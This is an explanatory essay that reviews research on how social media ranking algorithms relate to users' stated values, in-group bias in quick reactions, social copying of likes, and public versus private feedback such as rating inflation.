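*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) gave 250 X users sliders in July 2025 to raise or lower the same 19 values in their own feeds. The researchers compared the resulting order of posts with X's order using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average over 188 feeds was 0.06. X had already selected every post in the comparison, so this shows only that its ordering of those posts was almost unrelated to the values people chose. Participants recognised the feed they had designed 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but the experiment didn't test whether they liked it better.

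### Experiments that change the feed

Audits compare feeds as they are, but experiments can change what people see and then measure both their behaviour and their opinion of it. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran such an experiment with rude posts, and one of them describes it in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. For six weeks in the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube ran a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid every post and comment that its software predicted at least two people in ten would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

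Engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations on a combined index of time, clicks, posts and other activity, and people spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook. They made up for some of this by using other platforms, such as Reddit. A company that equated engagement with value would conclude that its users had lost something they wanted.

The researchers checked that conclusion in a separate experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in future, taking a higher price to indicate a worse experience. The results were mixed, and some toxic posts made people worse off. So the extra clicks reflected curiosity and were a poor guide to whether people would choose to read such posts again.

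In a later experiment comparing entire ranking systems, William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American Bluesky users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election (Northwestern University, *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*). Bluesky is a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another was chronological. The third favoured constructive posts and gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly.

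Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, but didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. After the election, people with the third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. So, at least on a left-leaning network over two months, a less hostile feed improved what people said about the platform with little loss of visible engagement.

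The largest of these experiments had less encouraging results. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings that promoted things like constructive discussion and reliable news on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. On average, daily active time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations, even though hostility between the parties also fell slightly.

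Two of the five rankings accounted for most of the worsening. One added news stories, and the other replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. Both added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, and the researchers suspect that these displaced posts people valued. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones produced no significant worsening. People may mind losing toxic posts less than losing posts from accounts they chose to follow.

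### What platforms learned from surveys and return visits

Companies can run such tests on far more people and for much longer, but they publish little. Cunningham and colleagues held a day-long workshop with 18 people, representing seven major platforms among them, and combined their experience with public and leaked documents. Much of what follows therefore relies on what participants reported, and the paper doesn't link them to particular companies.

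Platforms generally care most about retention, meaning whether people keep choosing to come back. Ranking by predicted engagement improves retention over a chronological feed, so engagement is some evidence of what brings people back. But short-term changes in engagement can reverse. Facebook removed some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. Many companies judge changes like these on two-week tests, which would have led to the wrong conclusion in both cases.

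Five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about individual posts, and several had trained models to predict the answers, as Meta does for Reels. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation in the answers. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was related to long-term retention but that others were not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on whether such models are related to retention.

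Survey answers also depend on the question. People give different answers when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make other people angry. On five-point scales, most people choose 4 or 5, and "worth your time" is so easy to satisfy that it barely separates good posts from very good ones. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, up to "absolutely outstanding".

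Surveys about the whole platform are even harder to use, because their results barely change when the ranking does. A major change to Facebook's ranking in 2018, meant to favour meaningful interaction between people, raised the number of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. If Facebook had relied only on satisfaction surveys, it would have struggled to tell most of its ranking changes apart.

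### Which channels come closest?

These studies measure feedback against different standards, including answers about posts, questionnaires about values, and return visits, so they support only a partial ranking of the types of feedback. Responses made by hiding or rejecting a post seem to match survey answers especially well. In 2022 Facebook tested a ranking that used this kind of feedback, and "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3%. But people gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, and some people use reports and blocks to attack accounts they dislike.

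On X, likes are a better guide than replies to the values people state. The evidence on reposts is less clear. In the audit by Epstein and colleagues, reposts gave similar results to likes, but a preprint by Petter Törnberg suggests that the two differ. According to *Was Aufmerksamkeit wert ist*, a report in the German outlet Netzpolitik, Törnberg found that X users like posts that show warmth and respect but favour insults and attacks when they repost. Both findings could be true, since people may repost insults aimed at someone they also oppose.

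Clicks probably match what people say they want less well than long viewing and other actions that take more effort. When YouTube started counting viewing time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks fell at first, but retention later rose. Retention measures return visits, though, and none of these studies shows whether long viewing matches people's stated wishes better than a like does.

The subject of a post may matter as much as the channel. Engagement and stated wishes agree reasonably well on most of what people see, and people wanted nearly two thirds of the tweets that Twitter picked for them. They disagree most clearly about political posts, and some platforms have adjusted for this. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, and two other platforms at the workshop said they also rank political and health posts by different rules from other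 posts.

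## How does group identity distort quick reactions?

What people click on may differ most from what they say they want when posts are political, partly because readers react to who is speaking and who is under attack, as well as to what a post says. Quick reactions seem especially prone to this. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) cites a large body of psychology research in which people favour their own group more when they decide quickly than when they decide slowly. The study, so far available only as a working paper, examines what a platform learns when it trains on the quick decisions.

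Nora may prefer posts by people of her own religion even after thinking it over, or she may skip posts by people of other religions only when she is scrolling in a hurry. Either way, the platform records fewer clicks on posts from outside her religion.

### A discount on out-group posts

In the paper's model, u is how much a person would value a post on reflection, g is 1 if an out-group member wrote it and 0 otherwise, and

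probability of a click = 1 / (1 + e^(−u × (1 − b × g))).

The bias b discounts the value of an out-group post before a person decides whether to click, and it is larger when she is in a hurry. If u is 1, Nora clicks on an own-group post about 73% of the time. She clicks on an equally valuable out-group post about 71% of the time if b is 0.1, and 67% if b is 0.3. A platform that ranks by clicks will put the out-group post lower even though she values both the same, and lower still if the platform learned from clicks she made in a hurry.

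However, the discount lowers the click rate on out-group posts only when u is positive. When u is negative, the discount moves it closer to zero, which raises the click rate. With u at −1 and b at 0.3, Nora clicks on 27% of own-group posts and 33% of out-group posts. In this formula, any click rate below 50% implies a negative u, and people click on far fewer than half the posts they see. Taken literally, the model therefore predicts that out-group authors have an advantage in most feeds.

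We can easily fix the flaw by subtracting a fixed amount b from u for every out-group post, as in the simple formula for Nora's likes. A penalty of 0.3 then lowers her click rate from 73% to 67% when u is 1, and from 27% to 21% when u is −1. The rest of the paper's argument depends only on bias lowering the response to out-group posts, and lowering it more when people hurry.

### Choosing films in a hurry

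Agan and colleagues tested this on 981 Americans, who each chose four films from a list of 42. Every film came with a real review and a name that suggested the reviewer's race and gender, as in "Amanda A. recommends...". The researchers assigned the names at random, so films with names from a participant's own group were on average no better than the others. Three films appeared at a time, and participants could click to load more. They knew they would get a link to watch one of their choices, and 72% later clicked it.

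About half the participants read that they had only five minutes and watched a clock count down in milliseconds. The rest read that they had plenty of time, fifteen minutes, and their clock counted in minutes. On average, the hurried group took just under four minutes and the unhurried group just under six, so the conditions probably differed more in pressure than in the time people needed.

Unhurried participants chose 17.8% of the films shown with out-group names, and their rate for own-group names was 1.4 percentage points higher (0.9 points in a regression from the same paper). Among hurried participants, the gap was 3.1 points. In the regression, the gap widened because hurry lowered the rate for out-group films from 18.2% to 16.4%, while the rate for own-group films stayed at about 19%.

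A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not repeat this pattern. The own-group advantage was 0.8 points without hurry and 0.5 points with it, whereas the theory predicts a larger advantage with hurry. Neither figure differs significantly from zero, but the experiment was too imprecise to rule out an advantage of two points in either condition. The definition of groups may be partly responsible, because a reviewer counted as own-group if they shared the participant's race or gender. For white men, the out-group was therefore only names suggesting women of another race, which made up about 15% of the names participants saw.

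Agan et al. (2025) plan a larger repeat with 3,200 white men in a trial registration also called *Automating Automaticity*. Hurried participants get five minutes in one version and one minute in the other, because the researchers don't know how fast people must go before they choose automatically. The registration, last updated in July 2025, gives no results.

### How an algorithm enlarges a small bias

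For each experiment, the researchers trained one ranking algorithm on hurried choices and another on unhurried ones. The algorithms predicted choices from ten facts, such as the film's rating, whether it belonged to the participant's favourite genre, and the race and gender of both the participant and the named reviewer. The researchers then tested both algorithms on a single group of people whose choices they had kept out of the training data.

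| Participants | Condition | Own-group advantage in people's choices | Own-group advantage in the algorithm's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 981 Americans | Unhurried | 1.4 points | 1.0 places |
| 981 Americans | Hurried | 3.1 points | 2.7 places |
| 753 white men | Unhurried | 0.8 points (not significant) | 1.9 places |
| 753 white men | Hurried | 0.5 points (not significant) | 3.3 places |

The algorithms clearly favoured users' own group even when the choices they had learned from did not. Agan and colleagues attribute this to averaging. Whether Nora picks a particular film depends mostly on things the algorithm has no record of, such as having seen it last month. The algorithm can only predict the average for all films that look alike in its data. Averaging removes the variation caused by these unrecorded factors, so the difference between groups is larger relative to the variation that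 remains.

In the paper's simulation, own-group posts have click rates one percentage point higher on average than out-group posts. Features available to the algorithm typically move a post's click rate by about one point, and features unavailable to it by about five. In random pairs with one post from each group, the own-group post has the higher true click rate about 56% of the time, but the higher predicted click rate about 76% of the time. Since a ranking depends only on the order of the predictions, out-group posts end up much lower than they would if ranked by true click rate.

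Averaging also spreads bias. If people avoid only some out-group posts, the algorithm may rank every post with the same recorded features lower. If it pools data across users, it may do this even in the feeds of people who have no bias.

In samples of 100 simulated posts, the gap between groups was usually too small to detect in the raw clicks but often detectable in the predictions. But if the true gap in that simulation were zero, the same test would find a "significant" gap in the predictions about 70% of the time, because the algorithm learns chance patterns in its training sample and repeats them without the noise. The gaps of 1.9 and 3.3 places therefore show that these algorithms favoured the white men's own group, which is what matters to anyone they rank. They are weak evidence that the men themselves did so, and even weaker evidence that hurry made the men more biased, since the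 raw gap was smaller among those who hurried.

Biased behaviour doesn't always produce an algorithm with the same bias, either. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that the result depends largely on whether the bias affects the outcome that the algorithm learns to predict or the selection of cases in its training data. When the outcome is a click, the algorithm reproduces people's reluctance to click on out-group posts. But suppose the platform trains on ratings that people give after opening a post, and Nora opens out-group posts only if they look exceptionally good. Her average rating for them will be high, so the algorithm may favour the out-group, which the paper calls "bias reversal".

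In a third experiment, Agan and colleagues tested how people respond to a biased ranking. They had 757 white men choose in a hurry from films shown either in random order or as ranked by the algorithm trained on the second experiment's hurried choices. The algorithm placed own-group films 8.3 places higher, about the same effect as being in the participant's favourite genre. The own-group advantage in choices was less than one point with the random order and about four points with the ranking. The instructions may explain some of this difference, because only the men who saw the ranking were told that the films were in order of what they would probably like most. A platform that trained its next algorithm on these choices would find a stronger own-group preference than it had started with.

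### The audits of Facebook

To look for the same effect on a real platform, the researchers compared two of Facebook's rankings. News Feed orders posts, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, respondents reported thinking more about adding a suggested friend than about reacting to a post, although the difference was only 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index. If haste increases bias towards one's own group, News Feed should favour users' own groups more than People You May Know does.

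Between March and October 2020, 662 American users shared their screens with a research assistant on a video call. They scrolled through the first 60 posts in their feed and rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see each one, while the assistant noted each poster's apparent race. About 440 of them also rated how familiar they found each person in 60 friend suggestions. The researchers then repeated the study with about 200 users in India, where they defined groups by religion, which names usually reveal.

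The next table shows how many places higher own-group members ranked than out-group members with the same rating, with 95% margins of error.

| Country | News Feed posts | Friend suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.19 (± 0.41) | −0.24 (± 0.43) |
| India | 1.11 (± 0.78) | 0.15 (± 0.68) |

For comparison, a post rose by 1.69 places when an American user wanted to see it one standard deviation more. It rose about 70% as much when the poster shared the user's race. Yet users rated posts from the two groups nearly identically, with 25.1% of own-group posts and 24.9% of out-group posts in the top quarter. These ratings cover only posts that Facebook had already placed among the first 60. If an out-group post has to be better to get that far, equal ratings could conceal users' mild preference for their own group.

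The paper also reports that, in the American data, own-group posts made up 44.7% of the posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that News Feed showed them, and 59.9% of the ten they had most recently liked, reacted to or commented on. Agan and colleagues interpret the rising shares as a "double penalty", in which the ranking shows users fewer out-group posts and users then pass over many of those that remain.

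I doubt that these shares support the second half of that claim. Own-group members wrote 60.1% of the posts by people in the sample, so a 44.7% share of the most wanted posts would seem to imply that users preferred the out-group, which their ratings don't show. The figures are consistent if the 44.7% and the 50.5% include posts by companies, which belong to neither group. With companies included, own-group members wrote about 44% of everything users scrolled through and about 51% of the first ten posts. If the 59.9% covers only posts by people, it matches the own-group share of people's posts in the feed, and users' reactions add no further bias. News Feed would still favour the own group, but with companies left out, the own-group share rises only from 60% of all posts to 63% of the first ten. The figure for reactions also comes from just 102 people, compared with 654 for the other two.

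### Is haste the cause?

The two Facebook rankings differ in much more than how hastily people use them. News Feed mostly ranks posts from people and groups the user has already chosen, while People You May Know ranks people she hasn't, and Facebook presumably trains the two on different responses. A user may also be closer to friends from her own group. If so, a ranking that favours people she often exchanges likes with would favour her own group even if she made no snap judgements about race. Agan and colleagues tested part of this explanation by asking 120 users how they knew each person. The own-group advantage was still 1.16 places among posts by people outside the family, but that comparison does not separate close friends from acquaintances.

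Users also answered different questions about the two rankings. They said how much they wanted to see each post, but only how familiar each suggested friend was. Nora may recognise a former colleague without wanting to befriend him, so the result for friend suggestions can't show that the ranking matches what users want. But race made little difference to the order of suggestions, since own-group and out-group members had almost the same average position even before adjusting for familiarity.

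The contrast between the two rankings is also less firm than it looks. It is clear in the unweighted American sample, but that sample was young, mostly female and about 40% Asian. When the researchers reweighted it to match the American population, the estimate for friend suggestions became 0.35 places in favour of participants' own group, with a margin of error wide enough to include the News Feed gap. In India the estimates for the two rankings differ by just under one place, which could plausibly be due to chance.

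Some users may have overstated their interest in posts by people from other groups, since they gave their ratings to an assistant who could see who had written each post. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 they asked had guessed. They add that hiding a preference would have required a running tally over 60 posts, and should also have distorted the answers about suggested friends. The answers from those 50 participants are reasonable evidence, but I find the other two points weaker. Someone can add a point to every post from another group without keeping a tally, and few people have a reason to exaggerate how familiar a stranger looks.

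The first film experiment is better evidence about haste than the audits, because the researchers assigned hurry at random and changed little else. The audits are good evidence that Facebook ranked own-group posts above posts by others that users wanted just as much, but they don't show how much of that gap came from quick reactions.

### Posts by the out-group and posts attacking it

In all these studies, the out-group member is the author or the recommender. However, when a post is about the out-group, this can increase engagement. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that this effect was much stronger than that of emotional language.

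*Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of nearly three million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each extra word referring to the other side was associated with a 35% to 57% higher chance that a news outlet's post would be shared, and a 65% to 180% higher chance for a post by a member of Congress. An extra negative word typically added much less, 5% to 8% for news outlets and 12% to 45% for members of Congress, and for conservative outlets on Facebook it was associated with less sharing. Posts about the other side drew more "angry" reactions, whereas politicians' posts about their own party drew more "love".

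Hedrih points out that algorithms also affect these numbers by deciding who sees a post and how often. If Facebook showed attacks to more people, attacks would get more shares even if readers were no keener to share them. Posts about opponents also tend to be negative, and *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* notes that researchers still need to test how the two features interact.

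An experiment that changes the feed partly avoids the problem of reach. The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes one in which a browser extension reordered people's feeds to raise or lower the amount of hostile political content they saw. Participants who saw less of it spent slightly less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. More exposure was associated with more anger and sadness among both Democrats and Republicans.

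The appeal of hostility also varies with events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined partisan accounts around the attempted assassination of Donald Trump on July 13, 2024, and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race eight days later. For both parties, hostility to the other side was usually the strongest predictor of engagement, but solidarity with one's own side became significantly more predictive immediately after these events. Earlier research had found similar shifts after terror attacks and military invasions, and *Social identity correlates of social media engagement* looked for them in the six months before and after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. A platform's model of its users could therefore differ depending on whether it was trained on engagement from June or late July 2024, even if nobody's values had changed.

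Group identity can both hold back posts by out-group members and promote posts that attack them, because the first effect depends on a post's author and the second on its target. Suppose the repaired formula has a penalty of 0.3 for an out-group author and a bonus of 1 for an attack on the out-group (both numbers are invented). Nora supports one of two parties and would rather read about gardening than politics.

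| Post | Value to Nora (u) | After penalty or bonus | Chance that she responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening tips from a supporter of her party | −1 | −1 | 27% |
| Equally good tips from a supporter of the other party | −1 | −1.3 | 21% |
| Attack on the other party by a supporter of hers | −1.5 | −0.5 | 38% |

A platform that ranks posts by Nora's responses will show her the attack first, although she values it least, and the other party's gardener last, although she values those tips as much as the ones from her own side. If many users are like Nora, supporters of each party will see many posts about the other side, many of them written by its opponents, and few posts from the other side itself.

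The penalty for an out-group author may not apply to every kind of response, since X users tended to reply to posts that conflicted with their values. Party may also differ from race and religion, because the feed that Milli and colleagues built from what people said they wanted contained fewer posts by political opponents than Twitter's ranking did. Agan and colleagues suggest estimating the effect of haste by comparing quick responses with slower ones or with survey answers. On Twitter, such a comparison might show that people keep some of their preference for their own party after reflection. Better measurement alone can't settle whether a platform should act on that preference, because the question is partly moral.

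## Does feedback change when other people can see it?

Nora liked the kitchen post because the old friend who wrote it would notice if she didn't. If nobody could see her likes, she might have scrolled past. Other people can also influence her before she responds. If the post already had 300 likes when she reached it, she might have assumed it was good and been more likely to like it.

When people copy one another, a total contains less evidence than its size suggests, even if everyone is sincere. Responding with an audience in mind causes a different problem, because a person may then misstate what she thinks even if she has never seen anyone else's response.

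### Seeing what others have said

Posts with many likes tend to attract more, perhaps because earlier likes influence people or because the posts are better. To separate these explanations, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran an experiment on a news site where readers vote on comments. They gave randomly chosen comments an artificial first vote, up or down, and left the rest alone. The site works much like Reddit, and the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*.

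An artificial up-vote made readers 32% more likely to vote a comment up and raised the comment's final rating by 25%. Artificial down-votes had no lasting effect, because readers tended to correct them. How strongly readers followed earlier votes varied with the topic and with whether they were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies. Muchnik and colleagues attribute the effect to a mix of changed opinions and extra votes from people who would otherwise not have voted, on a site where people already tended to vote comments up.

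Taylor (2013), in the *Science* paper on social influence bias, calls the result path dependence, meaning that a score depends partly on which votes came first by chance. Noise can then act like bias. If later readers see an accidental vote and follow it, the error in that comment's score no longer cancels out over many votes.

Chance events early on can determine which songs become hits. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 participants could download songs they had never heard. Only some participants could see what earlier ones had chosen. The researchers ran several copies of the market with visible choices, each with its own download counts, to test whether the same songs would succeed every time.

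Stronger social influence widened the gap between hits and flops and made hits harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the displayed popularity rankings, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered. If posts behave like songs, a like count can identify the best and worst posts but is a poor guide to how the rest rank.

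### How thousands of votes can rest on two opinions

Copying can be sensible for each person and still leave the group badly informed. Economists call this an *information cascade*. Suppose a recipe is equally likely to be good or bad, and readers try it one after another. Each reader's dish matches the recipe's true quality two times in three. She sees the earlier votes, but not the dishes behind them, and then votes up or down. If the evidence is tied, she goes by her own dish.

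By Bayes' rule, a successful dish doubles the odds that the recipe is good, and a failed one halves them. The table shows what a reader does when her own dish fails.

| Earlier votes | Odds that the recipe is good | Odds after her dish fails | Her vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | Down |
| Up, up | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Up |
| Down, up | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Down |
| Down, up, up | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | Down |
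| Down, up, up, up | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Up |

After two up-votes and no down-votes, the third reader votes up regardless of her own results in the kitchen, so later readers learn nothing from her vote. The fourth reader therefore faces the same odds and also votes up, as does everyone after her. Copying starts as soon as either side leads by two votes. Two matching votes in a row are not always enough, as the fourth row shows.

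From a tie, the next two dishes both point to the truth with probability 4/9 and both point away from it with probability 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, and the tie returns. A cascade is therefore four times as likely to be right as wrong, so one in five is wrong. Cascades start early, after 3.6 votes on average, and about 98% have started by the tenth vote. If 101 readers voted without seeing each other's votes, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. When readers can see the votes, a recipe with no down-votes has 4 to 1 odds of being good, whether it has two up-votes or 10,000.

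Real feedback is rarely this extreme, partly because some people know more than others. A cook whose results are right nine times in ten would trust her failed dish even if the odds were 4 to 1 that the recipe was good, and her down-vote would give later readers new information. The model also assumes that the recipe is good or bad for everyone, but two people can disagree about a song without either being wrong. Still, a platform that records what each reader saw before voting could adjust for copying by giving more weight to votes from people who had not yet seen the score.

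### Public and private answers

People also adjust what they say to suit whoever is watching. Survey researchers call this *social desirability bias*. *Polling Inferences* describes how people misreport their views, traits or behaviour when they know which answers will make them look good. A related term, *preference falsification*, means publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference because of social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran used the term in the title of a 1987 article.

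Such pressure can reinforce itself. In Hauk and Ortega's model (*Political Correctness and Elite Prestige*, 2023), people with unorthodox views are less likely to express them when their peers keep quiet. People can also give in to the pressure without cowardice or bad faith. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes an adviser who wants exactly what her listener wants but does not want to seem biased. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. Suppose Nora's council asks her whether a new cycle lane is working, and she has seen that it isn't. If she says so, her colleagues may decide that she dislikes cyclists. To avoid that, she might praise the lane whatever she had seen, but then they would learn nothing from her praise.

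Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, measured the gap between public and private views at two Californian universities. In three rounds between 2019 and 2023, 1,699 students rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 10. Some statements were on sensitive topics, such as reparations for slavery, and others were on less sensitive ones, such as abolishing the one-cent coin.

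Braghieri randomly assigned some students to a private condition, where they read that their answers would be completely anonymous. The others read that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers, and that the university's system already had their names. In the last round, the screen also displayed the student's name.

On sensitive topics, students in the public condition moved towards the view that was more acceptable on campus by about 0.13 standard deviations. The average shift on each statement ranged from 0.11 to 0.33 points on the 0-to-10 scale. Answers on the other topics barely changed. The estimated shift in the first round, with only 320 students, was 0.24 standard deviations, so the effect looks weaker now than it did in Braghieri's 2021 draft.

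Even a small average shift can make answers much less informative. Suppose an observer sees the answers of a randomly chosen Democrat and a randomly chosen student who is not one, and tries to pick out the Democrat. In the last round, the observer would have been right 82% of the time using private answers and 75% using public ones, compared with 50% by guessing. Before they knew who would see their answers, students had also decided how much of a possible $100 prize to give to a group that supports transgender athletes. Private answers about transgender athletes distinguished donors from non-donors 83% of the time, and public answers 73%. Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary from Braghieri's university, puts the overall loss of information at 30% to 50%.

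Public answers were less closely linked to donations than private answers were. This is evidence against the possibility that an audience made students think harder and give answers closer to their considered preferences. The private answers are still an imperfect standard, because some students may have doubted the promise of anonymity.

### When an observer can correct for the audience

Independents and Republicans shifted more than Democrats, most of whom already held the accepted view and had less to hide. Many Democrats' answers were also near the top of the scale, which may have left them less room to shift. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the difference between the groups was no larger on the statements where more Democrats gave the top answer.

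In the first round, the gap between liberals and everyone else was about two points in private, which was one and a half times the gap in public. Anyone who trusted the public answers would have misjudged mainly moderates and conservatives, and would have thought the campus was more united than it was.

Whether an observer can undo such a distortion depends on how much people differ in their concern for appearances. In Braghieri's model, a student chooses the statement that gives her the highest value of

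k × s × r × (the view her audience will think she holds) − (the cost of misstating her view).

Here k is her concern for her image, s is how sensitive the topic is, and r is the share of the audience that will learn what she said. Higher numbers stand for more admired views. Everyone tells the truth if s × r is low enough, but some people overstate their agreement once it passes a certain threshold.

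Suppose all students have the same k and add two points to their private views. An observer who knows this can subtract two to recover each private view, except near the top of the scale. Students who privately think 8, 9 and 10 all say 10, which Braghieri calls *pooling*.

Now suppose that half the students add two points and the rest add nothing. A public 7 could come from someone who thinks 7 or someone who thinks 5, and an observer can't tell which from the answer alone. Braghieri calls this *scrambling*. Away from the top of the scale, the observer can still correct the group's average by subtracting one, but not any individual's answer. If everyone who inflates belongs to the same party, she can also correct each party's average, provided she knows who belongs to which party and how much each party inflates. She could estimate the inflation using an anonymous survey of both parties.

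Without such an anchor, even people who know the setting well guess badly. Braghieri asked 656 other students to estimate the average private answers. According to Orlando, they tended to assume that public answers matched private ones unless the instructions drew attention to social pressure, in which case they tended to overestimate its effect. In an earlier version, most students failed to see that political leaning mattered most, and many wrongly expected white and male students to shift more than others.

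### What happened when X hid likes

On June 12, 2024, X stopped letting users see who had liked other people's posts. Authors can still see who liked their own posts, and the totals remain visible. If people had been holding back because others could see their likes, likes should have risen on posts that were embarrassing or controversial to endorse.

Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, tested this on 153,704 posts from the eight weeks before the change and the four weeks after it. They compared likes for 796 risky accounts (politicians, political influencers, extremists and sex workers) with likes for 249 safer ones, such as singers and gamers. Likes for the risky accounts rose by 1% relative to the safer ones (95% confidence interval −2.3% to +4.4%). Likes on the risky accounts' posts also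 did not rise detectably relative to reposts, which had stayed public.

In a separate survey, the researchers asked 203 American X users how likely they would be, from 0 to 100, to like posts on various topics. When likes were private, the average rose by three to five points on each of six sensitive topics, including from 35 to 40 on abortion. The change within each person was statistically significant on all six topics. The paper treats the group averages as essentially unchanged because their confidence intervals overlap, but the within-person change is the better test because the same people answered under both conditions. Participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, since they answered about public and private likes in the same survey.

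The increases were about 8% to 14% relative to the public answers. A rise of that size in actual likes would fall well outside the interval. However, 47% of participants first heard about the change from the survey. If only half of users knew about it, and they behaved as the survey suggests, likes would have risen by about 4% to 7%. The lower end of that range is just inside the interval. Chuai and colleagues conclude that the true effect is practically zero, using a threshold of 1% in either direction, but their data can't rule out an effect several times that size.

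Liking the accounts classed as risky may also not have carried much risk. Most of them belonged to politicians, and many users probably lose little by liking a post from their senator. Totals also can't show whether the meaning of a like changed. If some people started liking posts they had previously avoided, while others stopped liking posts they had endorsed only for show, the count could stay the same but become better evidence of what people value.

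### Ratings that can hurt someone

A rating can also affect the person who receives it, which gives the rater another reason to rate less than honestly. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that average ratings of sellers had risen substantially in five online marketplaces. A 2020 draft by Filippas and colleagues focuses on one of these, a site where employers hire freelancers for tasks such as programming and data entry. The share of jobs on the site with a five-star rating grew from 33% to 85% in six years.

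Some of the rise could reflect better work, so the researchers compared the stars with what employers wrote. They used early reviews to train a model on the link between words and stars, and estimated with it that less than half of the rise came from greater satisfaction. The rest was *rating inflation*, meaning that employers gave more stars for the same level of satisfaction. Work that employers called "terrible" received 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

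The site also asked employers for a private rating, which it initially hid from the worker and other employers. Private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave at least four stars in public.

Fear of revenge is one possible reason. The site revealed both sides' ratings at the same time, so workers could not retaliate with a low rating, but they could complain or speak badly of the employer elsewhere. Employers may also have wanted to avoid harming a worker's career.

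A change at the site helps to separate these motives. After ten months, the site began to show future employers each worker's average private rating. The "private" ratings began to rise at once, although the tone of the written comments changed little. The site released the averages in batches, so workers generally couldn't tell who had given which score. The rise therefore suggests that employers were reluctant to harm workers.

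Rating inflation can then cause more inflation. The average rating was 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 and 4.85 in May 2016. Four stars was above average in 2007, but by 2016 it was well below average and could lose a worker jobs. Employers who wanted to criticize a worker mildly without doing more harm than before had to give higher scores, which raised the average further.

Inflated ratings can still help buyers. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and estimated that after 25 transactions buyers can identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time, even though ratings are biased. But telling good sellers from bad ones is easier than ranking the good ones. When 85% of jobs receive five stars, an employer can't tell from the stars which of those jobs were merely competent and which were excellent.

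### What each kind of privacy removes

A platform can hide who responded, hide the totals, or ask people in private. Each option deals with a different part of the problem.

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding who responded | Pressure from onlookers | Copying of visible totals, and reluctance to harm the person rated |
| Hiding totals | Direct copying of the score | Pressure from anyone who can see names |
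| Asking in private | Pressure from onlookers, and copying if the totals are hidden too | Distrust of the promise of privacy, and the wish to think well of oneself |

X's version of hiding names would not affect Nora's like for her friend, because the friend can still see it. If a platform hid totals but still ranked posts by likes, an early lead would keep a post near the top of the feed, where more people would see it and like it. Readers would also lose a clue that helped separate the best songs from the worst in the music experiments.

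Private questions work only if people believe that their answers will stay private and won't be used against anyone. One solution is to make individual answers hard to interpret. In a version of the *randomized response* technique, each person secretly flips a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 70% of people say yes, about 50 of those percentage points come from the coin. The other 20 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 40% of people would truthfully say yes. The researcher can estimate the average without knowing whether any particular "yes" was truthful, but the estimate is noisier than one from direct answers.

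The same protection makes the method nearly useless for choosing Nora's next post, since her "yes" may have come from the coin. Even a private answer that looks honest usually has no consequences for the person giving it. Someone may repeat her party's line in a survey that nobody else will read, unless she has a reason not to, such as payment for accuracy.

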